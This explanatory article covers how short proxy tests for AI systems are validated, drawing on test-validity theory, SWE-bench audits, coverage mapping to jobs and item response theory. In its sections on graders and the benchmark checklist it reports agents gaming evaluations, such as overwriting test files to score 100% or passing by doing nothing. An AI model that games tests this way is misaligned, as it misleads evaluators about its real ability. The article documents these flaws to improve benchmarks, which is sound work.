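# Do short AI tests predict performance on real tasks? How proxy tests are validated, and why they can stop working as AI designs change

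## What a proxy test is and what it means for one to be valid

A proxy test is a quick or simple test whose score stands in for a result that would be impractical to measure directly. People who evaluate AI systems want to know how a system would perform on a target task, which can be a real job or a long, realistic evaluation of that job. Running the target task may take days, special equipment or expert judgement, so evaluators run a shorter test and treat its score as a sign of how the system would have done. Schools and employers have long used proxy tests on people, and most of the vocabulary for judging whether a proxy test works comes from psychology.

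Proxy tests are the norm in AI. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for large language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

### A job, a benchmark and a hundred questions

Someone who maintains software reads bug reports, decides which of them matter, finds the fault, changes the code, argues with colleagues about the change and deals with any problems it causes later. Testing an AI system on all of this would take too long, so many evaluators have used SWE-bench Verified instead, a benchmark of 500 repairs to 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Each item (a single question or task within a test) began as a bug report, or "issue", that someone has since resolved on GitHub, the website where the projects keep their code. The AI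 system receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code, and has to edit the code to fix the problem.

An automated grader then runs two groups of tests that the system never sees. Tests in the first group failed before the original human repair and passed after it, so passing them counts as evidence that the system has fixed the fault. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the human repair, so they catch repairs that break something else. The system has to pass both groups.

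The word "Verified" refers to a screening by software developers. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 items from a larger original benchmark, with three developers assigned to each item. OpenAI removed every item in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw, which eliminated 68.3% of them. Most of the remaining items are small repairs. The developers estimated that 196 of the benchmark's 500 repairs would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

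OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Of those items, 59.4% had material faults in their tests or descriptions. The benchmark is still a good worked example, partly because its faults are well documented.

SWE-bench Verified is itself a stand-in for real tasks, but its 500 small repairs still take money and a good deal of setup. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 100 questions from 19 existing benchmarks of short questions, chosen because their weighted scores best predict a model's result on SWE-bench Verified. The average error is about two percentage points, and the test costs well under 1% as much to run.

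SWE-bench Verified is the target task for the hundred questions, but it is also a proxy for the job of maintaining software. Using the hundred-question score to forecast performance on the job therefore assumes both that the score predicts the benchmark result and that the benchmark result predicts performance on the job. Evidence for one of these assumptions is not evidence for the other. If the benchmark marks a good repair as wrong, a perfect predictor of the benchmark will also predict a failure.

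### Five ways to cut a job down

The simplest way to make a test cheaper is to use fewer items. Cost falls roughly in proportion to the number of items, and precision falls too, but more slowly. If a system would pass half of a very large pool of repairs, its score on a random 500 of them would typically be off by about 2 percentage points, and its score on a random 50 by about 7. Small samples also tend to miss unusual work. A kind of fault that turns up once in 200 repairs is absent from nearly four in five random samples of 50. Removing only a few items does little harm. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI gives results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page for the 484 of 500 items that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

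Evaluators can also make the items simpler. A short question needs one call to the model and no working environment, but it leaves out much of what makes the real task long, such as using tools over many steps and recovering from one's own errors. The simplification isn't always obvious. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because contestants can't use a calculator. Results on those problems would not predict performance with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

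Another way to save time is to test only one stage of a job. The evaluator supplies everything that comes before that stage and ignores everything after it. In SWE-bench Verified, someone else has already noticed the problem and written it up, and the exercise ends when the tests have run. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the issue deserved attention or whether the repair will cause problems years later. A related benchmark, SWT-Bench, covers a different stage, in which the system writes tests that expose a bug but does not have to repair it. Neither benchmark requires the system to build on its own earlier decisions, including the bad ones, across the whole job.

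An automated grader saves the time an expert would spend reading the work. Such graders are very common; Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer. But a grader can miss problems it does not check for, so a maintainer may refuse a repair that passes every test. Sometimes the check itself is wrong. OpenAI gives an example from the original SWE-bench, in which the reported bug was that a function ignored one of its settings. A repair passed the hidden test only if it also displayed a particular warning, word for word, and the developers had settled that wording in a discussion the system could not read. Graders can also pass work that should fail. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act over many steps with tools) in which an agent that did nothing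 passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.

A test can also use a simulated setting, such as a sealed copy of the code or an invented customer, which costs less than the real thing and keeps a blundering system from hurting anybody. But simulation can distort the results. Caban reports an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues with shop-assistant tasks, in which success rates moved by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Sometimes no setting is right. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) consider a test of whether a system can discover new security holes in software. With internet access, the system may just look up a known hole, but removing access makes the test less realistic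 because a real attacker would have it.

Most tests make several of these cuts at once. Caban suggests multiplying the shares of valid signal that survive each cut. With percentages made up for illustration, a test that keeps 70% of the signal in its choice of tasks, 80% in its simulation and 75% in its grading would keep at most 42% overall. He offers this as a heuristic rather than a theorem, and he could not put a number on the grading term for any of the benchmark configurations he examined. It is probably best taken as a warning against judging a test by its strongest component.

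### Predicting the job and measuring the ability

Saying that a test score predicts job performance is different from saying that it measures the abilities the job uses, but people confuse the two claims. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the source of much of the modern vocabulary of test validity, illustrates the difference with a test in which job applicants manipulate blocks. The employer has no interest in blocks, but the test is good enough for him if the score predicts something he does care about.

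A proxy test can predict performance on a task even if few of its questions resemble that task. Of the 100 questions that Song and colleagues' method picked to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 involve understanding images and only 7 involve writing code, although the benchmark's code repairs involve only text. They explain that the method favours questions that separate strong models from one another. Most of the calibration models (the AI systems scored on both proxy and target to estimate the relation between the two) could already answer the coding questions, so those questions did little to distinguish them. This mismatch doesn't count against the forecast, but it is a strong reason not to call the 100 questions a test of code repair.

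Cronbach and Meehl show what the stronger claim requires. In their example, a measure correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 none.) If the measure is used only to predict sweaty palms, the correlation and the conditions of the study are all one needs to report. But if someone claims that it reflects proneness to anxiety, other explanations have to be considered. It might instead reflect academic ambition, since ambitious students dread failing. To defend the claim, one has to show that the measure also correlates with other signs of anxiety, such as tenseness that acquaintances notice, and does not correlate with things that ambition would predict, such as vocational aims.

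Even when a test forecasts performance well, it is useful to know what the test measures, because a correlation only summarizes cases that somebody has already examined. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in situations for which no correlation exists yet, and must then rely on what is known about the underlying trait. Someone assessing an AI system built in a new way is in much the same position.

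### Content, criterion and construct validity

These distinctions go back to a committee of the American Psychological Association, which between 1950 and 1954 worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. The committee named four types of validity. Two are closely related, and merging them leaves three.

*Content validity* is the degree to which a test's items cover what the job demands. Test designers define the full set of relevant tasks and sample from it systematically, so the case for content validity depends largely on arguments about which tasks belong in that set. SWE-bench Verified might be a tolerable sample of small, clearly described bugs in popular Python projects, but it poorly represents the full range of a maintainer's work.

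*Criterion validity* is the degree to which test scores predict results on the target task, called the "criterion". To measure it, an investigator gives subjects the test, independently obtains their criterion results, and computes the correlation between the two. The committee called this predictive validity when the criterion results come later, and concurrent validity when both come at about the same time, as when a school considers replacing dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test. The hundred questions are also a concurrent case. A weakness of this method is that the criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test, as Cronbach and Meehl warn.

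*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A construct is an attribute assumed to underlie performance, such as anxiety or reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs too, since nobody can measure them directly, as one can measure height. Evidence for construct validity comes from comparing scores across tests. Scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and should correlate less with scores on tests of other things (discriminant validity).

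Validity is a matter of degree. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores reflects something other than creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require some creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share would lie between 36% and 84%, and ranges this wide are typical. Of the AI benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

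Psychologists later came to distrust the division of validity into types. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that content and criterion evidence are parts of one inquiry into what a score means, and that validity is a property of this meaning, not of the test. On his view, we can't say whether SWE-bench Verified is valid until we specify what its scores are supposed to be evidence of. This seems right, though the three terms remain useful because each calls for a different kind of study.

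Messick also names two ways a score can go wrong, and they fit the five cuts well. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, which is the usual danger with short, simple or single-stage tests. It may also measure something irrelevant to the construct, which can make an item too hard or too easy. The hidden test that required an exact warning made an item too hard, while the airline tasks were too easy because an agent could pass them by doing nothing.

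### Why a repeatable score can still be wrong

Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated measurements. Repeating a measurement can mean using another sitting, another version of the test, or another qualified rater. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter in the American Educational Research Association's standards for testing, counts variation from all three as error.

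A test needs some reliability to be useful. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.64 can reach a correlation of at most 0.80. But a reliable test is not necessarily valid. The idle agent will pass 38% of airline tasks every time, and that score is not evidence of any ability. Agreement among judges doesn't establish validity either. Caban notes that if a simulated customer behaves unlike any real one, judges can agree completely about transcripts that are themselves distorted.

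How repeatable a score looks also depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. A language model takes a test like SWE-bench inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI notes that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Ten runs with the early harness might have produced similar scores and still been a poor measure of what the model could do.

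### Validated on whom?

Every correlation between test scores and job performance comes from a particular group of test-takers. A bar exam may be a reasonable sign that a person is fit to practise law, because someone who has learned enough law to pass has usually picked up other skills along the way, such as reading a client's letter or noticing that a document is missing. The exam can therefore leave those skills untested when the test-takers are people.

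Nobody has shown that a language model that passes the bar exam also has the practical skills that tend to accompany a pass in people. The model may have absorbed many legal texts and sample questions without ever handling a case. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as saying, "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day". That is also true for human candidates, but there is some reason to expect their exam results to reflect their ability at work.

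Roig also recounts a test of GPT-4 by the same two critics on the programming contest site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published later. A person who solved the older problems would very likely have solved some of the newer ones too. GPT-4's score on the older problems seems to have largely reflected memory, so the same score meant different things for the person and the model. Exams for people also miss weaknesses that people don't have. Examiners have little reason to ask the same question in several wordings, but Bean and colleagues point out that language models can be sensitive to small changes in phrasing. About 38% of the benchmarks in their review drew on human exams or other existing material.

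The American testing standards, as summarized by the California State Personnel Board, require anyone who uses a test in a way that nobody has validated to justify the new use and, if necessary, collect new evidence. Giving an exam for lawyers to a machine is clearly a new use, and giving last year's proxy test to this year's AI system may be one too. Song and colleagues fitted their hundred questions to 14 models, and they warn that the error may grow for a model with a substantially different architecture or training method.

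## Checking that the test covers what the job demands

To establish a test's content validity, personnel psychologists first describe the job through *job analysis*. An analyst lists what people in the job do and which skills they use, usually by interviewing and observing them. Each activity then gets a weight, such as its share of working time or a rating of its importance. Next, someone reads every test item and decides which activities it exercises. The test under-represents an activity that has a large weight but few items, and doesn't measure an activity that has none.

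### A small example

Suppose a software maintainer divides her week among four activities, and an evaluator gives an AI system a 50-item test. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Activity | Share of her week | Items | Share of items | Items the system passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bug reports | 20% | 0 | 0% | – |
| Repairing faults | 30% | 40 | 80% | 36 |
| Reviewing colleagues' changes | 35% | 5 | 10% | 2 |
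| Answering users' questions | 15% | 5 | 10% | 3 |

The system passes 41 of the 50 items, or 82%, but most of that score comes from repairs. When each pass rate is weighted by the share of the week the activity takes, the three activities that the test covers contribute 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.50 to the overall success rate. The test doesn't cover sorting bug reports, which takes the other 20% of the week. The system's success rate on that work could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so its overall rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

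Reweighting can correct the balance only among the kinds of work that the test already includes. It also makes the result depend heavily on a few items. If the system had passed one more of the five reviewing items, the weighted result would have risen by 7 percentage points.

The choice of weights matters too. The maintainer might spend an hour a month handling reports of security holes, so that work would count for almost nothing in a test weighted by time, even though a mistake there could do more harm than a month of bad repairs. Using importance ratings instead would increase its weight, but people probably disagree more about importance than about hours.

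### Mapping 43 benchmarks to American jobs

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, carried out this kind of analysis on 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks in total. They used O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their activities, to classify work by domain, with 23 job families at the top level, and by skill, with 41 activities at the finest level. They weighted both classifications using official employment and pay figures for 1,016 occupations. For skills, they also multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by O*NET's rating of how important the skill is there.

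The language model GPT-5 did the mapping by reading each task's instructions along with both classifications and picking every branch that applied. To limit the cost, the researchers sampled 10,288 tasks, drawing from each benchmark until more tasks added little coverage. GPT-5 found a valid place for 91.2% of the sampled tasks in the domain classification and 95.5% in the skill classification.

Wang and colleagues describe two checks on this mapping. In one, two human annotators and the model agreed on about 90% of 90 randomly chosen tasks. In the other, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and accepted 92% of the domain labels and 93% of the skill labels. The students were judging labels the model had already assigned, which probably made agreement more likely than if they had labeled the tasks themselves. Vague tasks caused most of the disagreements. For example,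 building a music recommendation system could count as media work or computing.

The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a domain with only 7.6% of US employment. Other work that people do largely on computers hardly appears. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%. The benchmarks mainly test skills in getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment after weighting by importance. They rarely test skills that involve dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check.

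Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain classification and 85.4% of the skill classification. These percentages are generous, because a branch counts as covered if it contains a single task. By the same measure, the maintainer's test above would cover 75% of her job. Individual benchmarks vary a lot. The original SWE-bench covers 13.0% of domains and 17.1% of skills, while GDPval, a set of 220 office tasks from many occupations, covers 47.8% and 58.5%.

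A task can also belong to an occupation without representing it well. Wang and colleagues found that 27.0% of tasks required only one skill and only 8.5% spanned more than three domains, whereas real work tends to mix skills and domains. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't improve coverage. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports its benchmark's coverage of each occupation, and the 114 items relevant to economists cover only 2 of the 10 work activities relevant to that job.

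Broad categories can hide such gaps. *BizCompass* (2026), which presents another business benchmark, matched O*NET tasks from 126 occupations to its own topics and concluded from the broad coverage that the benchmark "reflects real work". But one topic, risk management, accounted for 76% of the tasks in its analyst role. A category that broad will match almost anything an analyst does, so the match is weak evidence that the questions resemble the work.

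Wang and colleagues recommend that test designers aim for broad coverage or else choose neglected domains where much of the work is digital, such as management and law. They also recommend making tasks realistic and complex, preferably by having people write them, and basing any machine-written tasks on combinations of skills that occur in real jobs. Finally, they recommend scoring intermediate steps, because a single pass or fail at the end doesn't show how far a system got.

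### What the work must produce and what the grader checks

A test item can involve the right activity while its grader checks only a small part of the result. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every benchmark of office and professional work come with a short record of four things: the activity it represents, the setting (including the materials and tools supplied), the product the work must produce, and the part of that product that is scored. For the first entry, it lists 18 activities, such as analysis, inspection and record-keeping, derived by clustering thousands of O*NET task descriptions and reviewing the results by hand.

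Comparing the last two entries shows what the grader misses. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the system has to write a script that uploads a local file of user records to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file of the right format in the right place. None of them compares the uploaded records with the originals. Hua and colleagues wrote one script that uploaded five made-up users, another that uploaded only the first row, and a third that scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. Adding one line that compared the records made all three fail.

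They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. In 13, a system could pass even after altering content that the source data should have determined. Two authors classified the tasks independently, agreed on 21 of the 25, and settled the rest against written definitions. For most tasks the finding is based only on reading the test code, but they confirmed it in two by running faulty scripts. One script never queried the customer-support system it was supposed to archive. It uploaded an empty table, reported that it had archived nothing, and passed all 14 tests.

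A benchmark can leave out part of a job without being faulty. One GDPval task is to create a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. In a real grants office, somebody would also have to approve the tool and file it, but neither the task nor the benchmark is claimed to cover those steps. Hua and colleagues call this a scope boundary, which limits what one may conclude from the score but doesn't require a change to the benchmark. They reserve the term "evaluation gap" for something that the task or the benchmark's claims require but the grader doesn't check, like the contents of the uploaded file.

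### Testing the items and the graders

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned such concerns into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist centres on two conditions. *Task validity* means that a system can solve an item if and only if it has the ability in question. An item violates this condition if a capable system can't solve it, for example because a required website is down, or if an incapable system can solve it with a shortcut. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. A score is sound evidence of ability only when both conditions hold.

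Much of the checklist is practical. Designers should write a program that solves each item, to prove that a solution exists, and keep the answers where the system can't reach them. They should also check trial runs for odd results. If systems fail easy items, those items may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Before using a language model as a grader, designers should measure how often its grades match people's and how often they stay the same when it grades the same answer again.

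Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The table gives the errors they measured in five of these and in CVE-Bench, their own benchmark, which they repaired using the checklist.

| Benchmark | Fault | Error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and others accept any reply that contains the right text | An agent that prints out the whole database can score 40% |
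| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the files that hold the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | About 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena, use of websites | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
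| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 percentage points too low |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web applications | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | About 33 percentage points too high |

The idle agent from the previous section scored 38% on τ-bench tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. The designers had included impossible tasks to test whether an agent would recognise, for example, that a ticket was non-refundable. The correct outcome was to leave the booking unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed.

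The SWE-Lancer figure is the score a cheating agent could achieve and doesn't mean that any published score was false, whereas the OSWorld figure is what an actual agent lost. Small errors can also change rankings when many systems have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect repairs, and they report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

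The ten benchmarks came from a pool of 17, and large AI developers had used nearly all of the 17 between January 2024 and March 2025. The failure rate of seven in ten therefore can't be generalized to all benchmarks, and the designers may have fixed some of the faults since.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

A carefully built test can still have many faults. SWE-bench Pro is a later set of longer programming tasks, intended to improve on SWE-bench Verified. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that engineers built the software environments, experts wrote out the problem and its requirements, and reviewers verified the tests. OpenAI recommended the benchmark when it gave up SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after an audit of the 731 public tasks led it to estimate that about 30% were broken.

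OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two ways of finding broken tasks. In the first, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could access the code and run tests then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review of the flagged tasks, five experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and this process found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. For the kinds of defect that the agents had identified, the engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of cases.

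The audit sorted the defects into four types:

- Overly strict tests insist on details of implementation that the instructions never mention, so they reject working solutions.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a system could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.
- Misleading instructions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

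The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified a single space where the hidden test required two, so a system that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI traces many of the defects to the tasks' origin in real projects, where developers had written the tests to check one particular change after discussing it among themselves.

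Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other three types of fault mostly lower them. The net effect is hard to work out because systems may still pass some broken tasks. Leading models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, which leaves 24.7% with one of the faults that tend to reject good work. If no system could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be 75.3%. The best models must therefore have passed some of them, whether by guessing the unstated details, by getting past tests that were only partly faulty, or by having seen the original solutions (discussed in a later section). The 80.3% score therefore can't be read simply as an underestimate or an overestimate of what the models can do.

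OpenAI ran this audit itself, and it sells coding agents that compete on such benchmarks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro in an independent ranking, against 64 to 84 on other tests. On the other hand, OpenAI was retracting its own advice. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check them. The engineers also reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit would have missed any defects in the other tasks.

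Outside work supports the general finding but not the exact figure. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a corrected version of the benchmark. Its makers collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems from the same 731 and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. The paper also gives a reason for caution about AI auditors, which can flag a defective task for the wrong reason. When researchers compared such auditors' findings with defects that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged, they found that counting every flagged task as a successful detection overstated the detection rate by up to 54 percentage points.

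OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks for testing models. That might remove some of the defects inherited from old projects, but it is unlikely to remove them all. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote the instructions from scratch and reviewed them, and classed 29 of its 113 tasks as underspecified. It classed a task this way if the instructions omitted a requirement and most of the models that passed the task had ignored that requirement.

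### Coverage is not prediction

Job analysis and audits of this kind can show that a test omits half the job or rewards the wrong behaviour, but not that its scores predict anything, because they don't compare those scores with results on the job. In the maintainer example, the shares of time and items would be the same even if the highest-scoring systems turned out to be the worst maintainers.

A test can forecast performance well even if it covers the job poorly, as the hundred questions for SWE-bench Verified do. A test that covers the job very well might still forecast nothing if its items were so easy that every system passed them. Hua and colleagues therefore distinguish a representative sample of work, which can support claims about the work it samples, from a simpler test that forecasts performance. The simpler test needs a record of successful predictions in the same domain, which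 experts can't supply by inspecting its items.

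## Predicting a long benchmark from a short one

To build a record of predictions, an evaluator scores several calibration models on both the short test and the long benchmark, fits a formula that predicts the long benchmark score from the short test score, and tries the formula on a model not used in the fitting. The result is direct evidence of criterion validity, although the criterion is a longer benchmark and not the job itself.

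### Fitting a line and leaving one model out

Suppose five models have taken both tests, with these hypothetical scores out of 100.

| Model | Short test | Long benchmark | Prediction when left out | Error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 28.0 | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| B | 50 | 34 | 36.3 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| C | 60 | 44 | 41.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 70 | 46 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
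| E | 80 | 56 | 53.0 | 3.0 | 17.5 |

The simplest formula is a straight line fitted by least squares, which means the line with the smallest total squared error. If the evaluator fitted the line to all five models and then measured its errors on those same models, its predictions would look more accurate than they are, because those models' scores determined where the line went.

*Leave-one-out testing* avoids this. The evaluator sets model E aside and fits the line to the other four, which gives a predicted benchmark score of 6.6 + 0.58 × the short-test score. The prediction for E is 53 and its actual score is 56, an error of 3 points. Repeating this for each model gives five errors, which average 2.6 points.

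Whether an error of 2.6 points is good depends on how much the models' scores differ. An evaluator who ignored the short test and guessed the average of the other four models would miss by 10 points, so the test removes about three quarters of the error. But if all five models had scored between 43 and 45, guessing the average would have missed by only about a point, and a test with an error of 2.6 points would have made the forecast worse.

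Real proxy tests have many items, and the evaluator has to choose them before fitting anything. The items can come from the long benchmark itself or from other tests that are cheaper to run.

### Running fewer of the benchmark's own items

A random sample of a benchmark's items needs no calibration models at all. Its pass rate is an unbiased estimate of the full score, and the only problem is that small samples are imprecise. To get more out of each item, researchers have borrowed *item response theory* from the testing of people. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty d and a discrimination a, and it sets the probability of a correct answer at

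1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

If an item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, a model of ability 1 passes it 50% of the time, a model of ability 2 passes 88% of the time, and a model of ability 0 passes 12% of the time. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the models of ability 2 and 0 would pass 62% and 38% of the time, so the item would distinguish between them much less well.

The calibration models' answers provide estimates of a and d for every item. A new model then answers a few items, which gives an estimate of its ability. The formula uses that estimate to calculate the probability that the model would pass each item it hasn't attempted. The average of those probabilities is the model's predicted score on the whole benchmark.

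The theory also shows which items are most useful to run. An item gives a² × p × (1 − p) units of information about ability, where a is the item's discrimination and p is the probability that the model passes. Information is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing, and it adds up across items. The variance of an unbiased ability estimate can't be lower than 1 divided by the total information. At an even chance, the item with discrimination 2 gives 1 unit and the item with discrimination 0.5 gives about 0.06, so one item of the first kind gives as much information as 16 of the second. An adaptive test therefore updates the ability estimate after each answer and picks the most informative item left.

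An early application to language models, tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024), used item response theory to shrink benchmarks. It also grouped items that the calibration models tended to get right or wrong together, so that one item could represent each group. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) predicted a new model's scores even on tasks from which the model had answered no items. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks, and estimated several abilities for each model instead of one, including a general ability that affects performance on every item.

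In each of 20 random splits, they estimated the item parameters from 55 models and tested the predictions on the other 10. After only 16 adaptively chosen items, the average error on 112 held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points. Using eight times as many items (128) brought it below 6, an improvement of about one point, which suggests that most of the remaining error doesn't come from having too few answers. Considering how much text each item required when choosing items helped more. It cut the text a model had to process to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 22,000. The main analysis left out models built for extended reasoning, but a preliminary check suggests that the results hold for them too.

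Agent benchmarks have fewer items and far fewer calibration models, so Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, tried to choose items without using past results. They compared 14 selection methods on ten agent benchmarks and measured how much the pass rate on the chosen items differed from the pass rate on all items. On SWE-bench Verified, where they had results for 13 agents, choosing 100 of the 500 items at random gave a median error of 3.3 percentage points. Sampling theory predicts about the same error for an agent that passes 73% of the benchmark.

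A method called Category Partition reduced the error to 1.8 points. It sorts the items into categories by features such as the project, the length of the bug report and whether the report includes an error trace, then takes one item from each category in turn. For one agent, running 100 items cut the cost from $225 to $47. Across the ten benchmarks combined, the method was significantly more accurate than random choice, and it had the lowest error of all the methods on five of them. But on a set of competitive programming problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. Taking items from each category in turn gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, which may explain the larger error.

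Asgari and colleagues also tried picking the items that about half of the other agents pass. Under item response theory, many of these would count as highly informative, yet the error on SWE-bench Verified was 12.6 points. The chosen items were harder than the full benchmark, with agents typically failing about 40% of them compared with 27% of the full set. Items that are good for ranking agents may therefore give a badly wrong score when the evaluator uses a plain pass rate. An estimate that adjusted for each item's difficulty could correct this.

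### How PACE chooses a hundred cheaper questions

Song and colleagues report that SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 per item to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so 100 items cost about $119. Most of the 19 cheap benchmarks used by PACE, the method introduced in the first section, cost less than two cents per question, so a hundred questions typically cost a dollar or two. PACE predicts performance on four agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWT-Bench, SWE-bench Multimodal (whose bug reports include images) and GAIA (whose questions require web browsing and other tools).

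PACE starts with a table of 14 models' results on 44,238 candidate questions and gives each question two ratings. The first is its *rank correlation* (Spearman correlation) with the target benchmark, which compares the order of the models on the question with their order on the benchmark. PACE ignores the sign of the correlation, so a question that better models tend to get wrong can also rate highly.

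The second rating is *leverage*. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, summarizes the large table as a few patterns in how the models' answers differ. Each question has a weight in each pattern, and its leverage is the sum of the squares of those weights. A question with high leverage strongly reflects the main differences between the models, whatever the target is.

PACE then makes two lists, which together contain the hundred questions. One has the questions with the highest rank correlations, and the other has those with the highest product of correlation and leverage. A regression on each list predicts the target score, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the two. PACE uses held-out validation to choose this weight and the number of questions in each list. If the same 14 models were used both to make these choices and to measure the final error, the measured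 error is somewhat too low.

The target scores are uncertain, since a different few hundred items would have given each model a slightly different score. Song and colleagues address this by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing a new set of target items at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score. They do this 300 times and fit the regression to all the resulting scores. On SWE-bench Verified, bootstrapping reduced the error from 2.75 to 2.09 points and raised the rank correlation from 0.39 to 0.67. It isn't obvious why it helps so much, because in a least-squares fit, 300 noisy copies of a score have nearly the same effect as the score itself, although they weaken any penalty on large weights. Such a large improvement from a change in the fitting suggests that the ranking is fragile.

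In the leave-one-out test, PACE sets aside one model at a time and chooses the questions again using only the other 13, so the model being predicted has no influence on which questions it gets. The errors therefore measure the accuracy of the whole procedure rather than that of one fixed list of a hundred questions.

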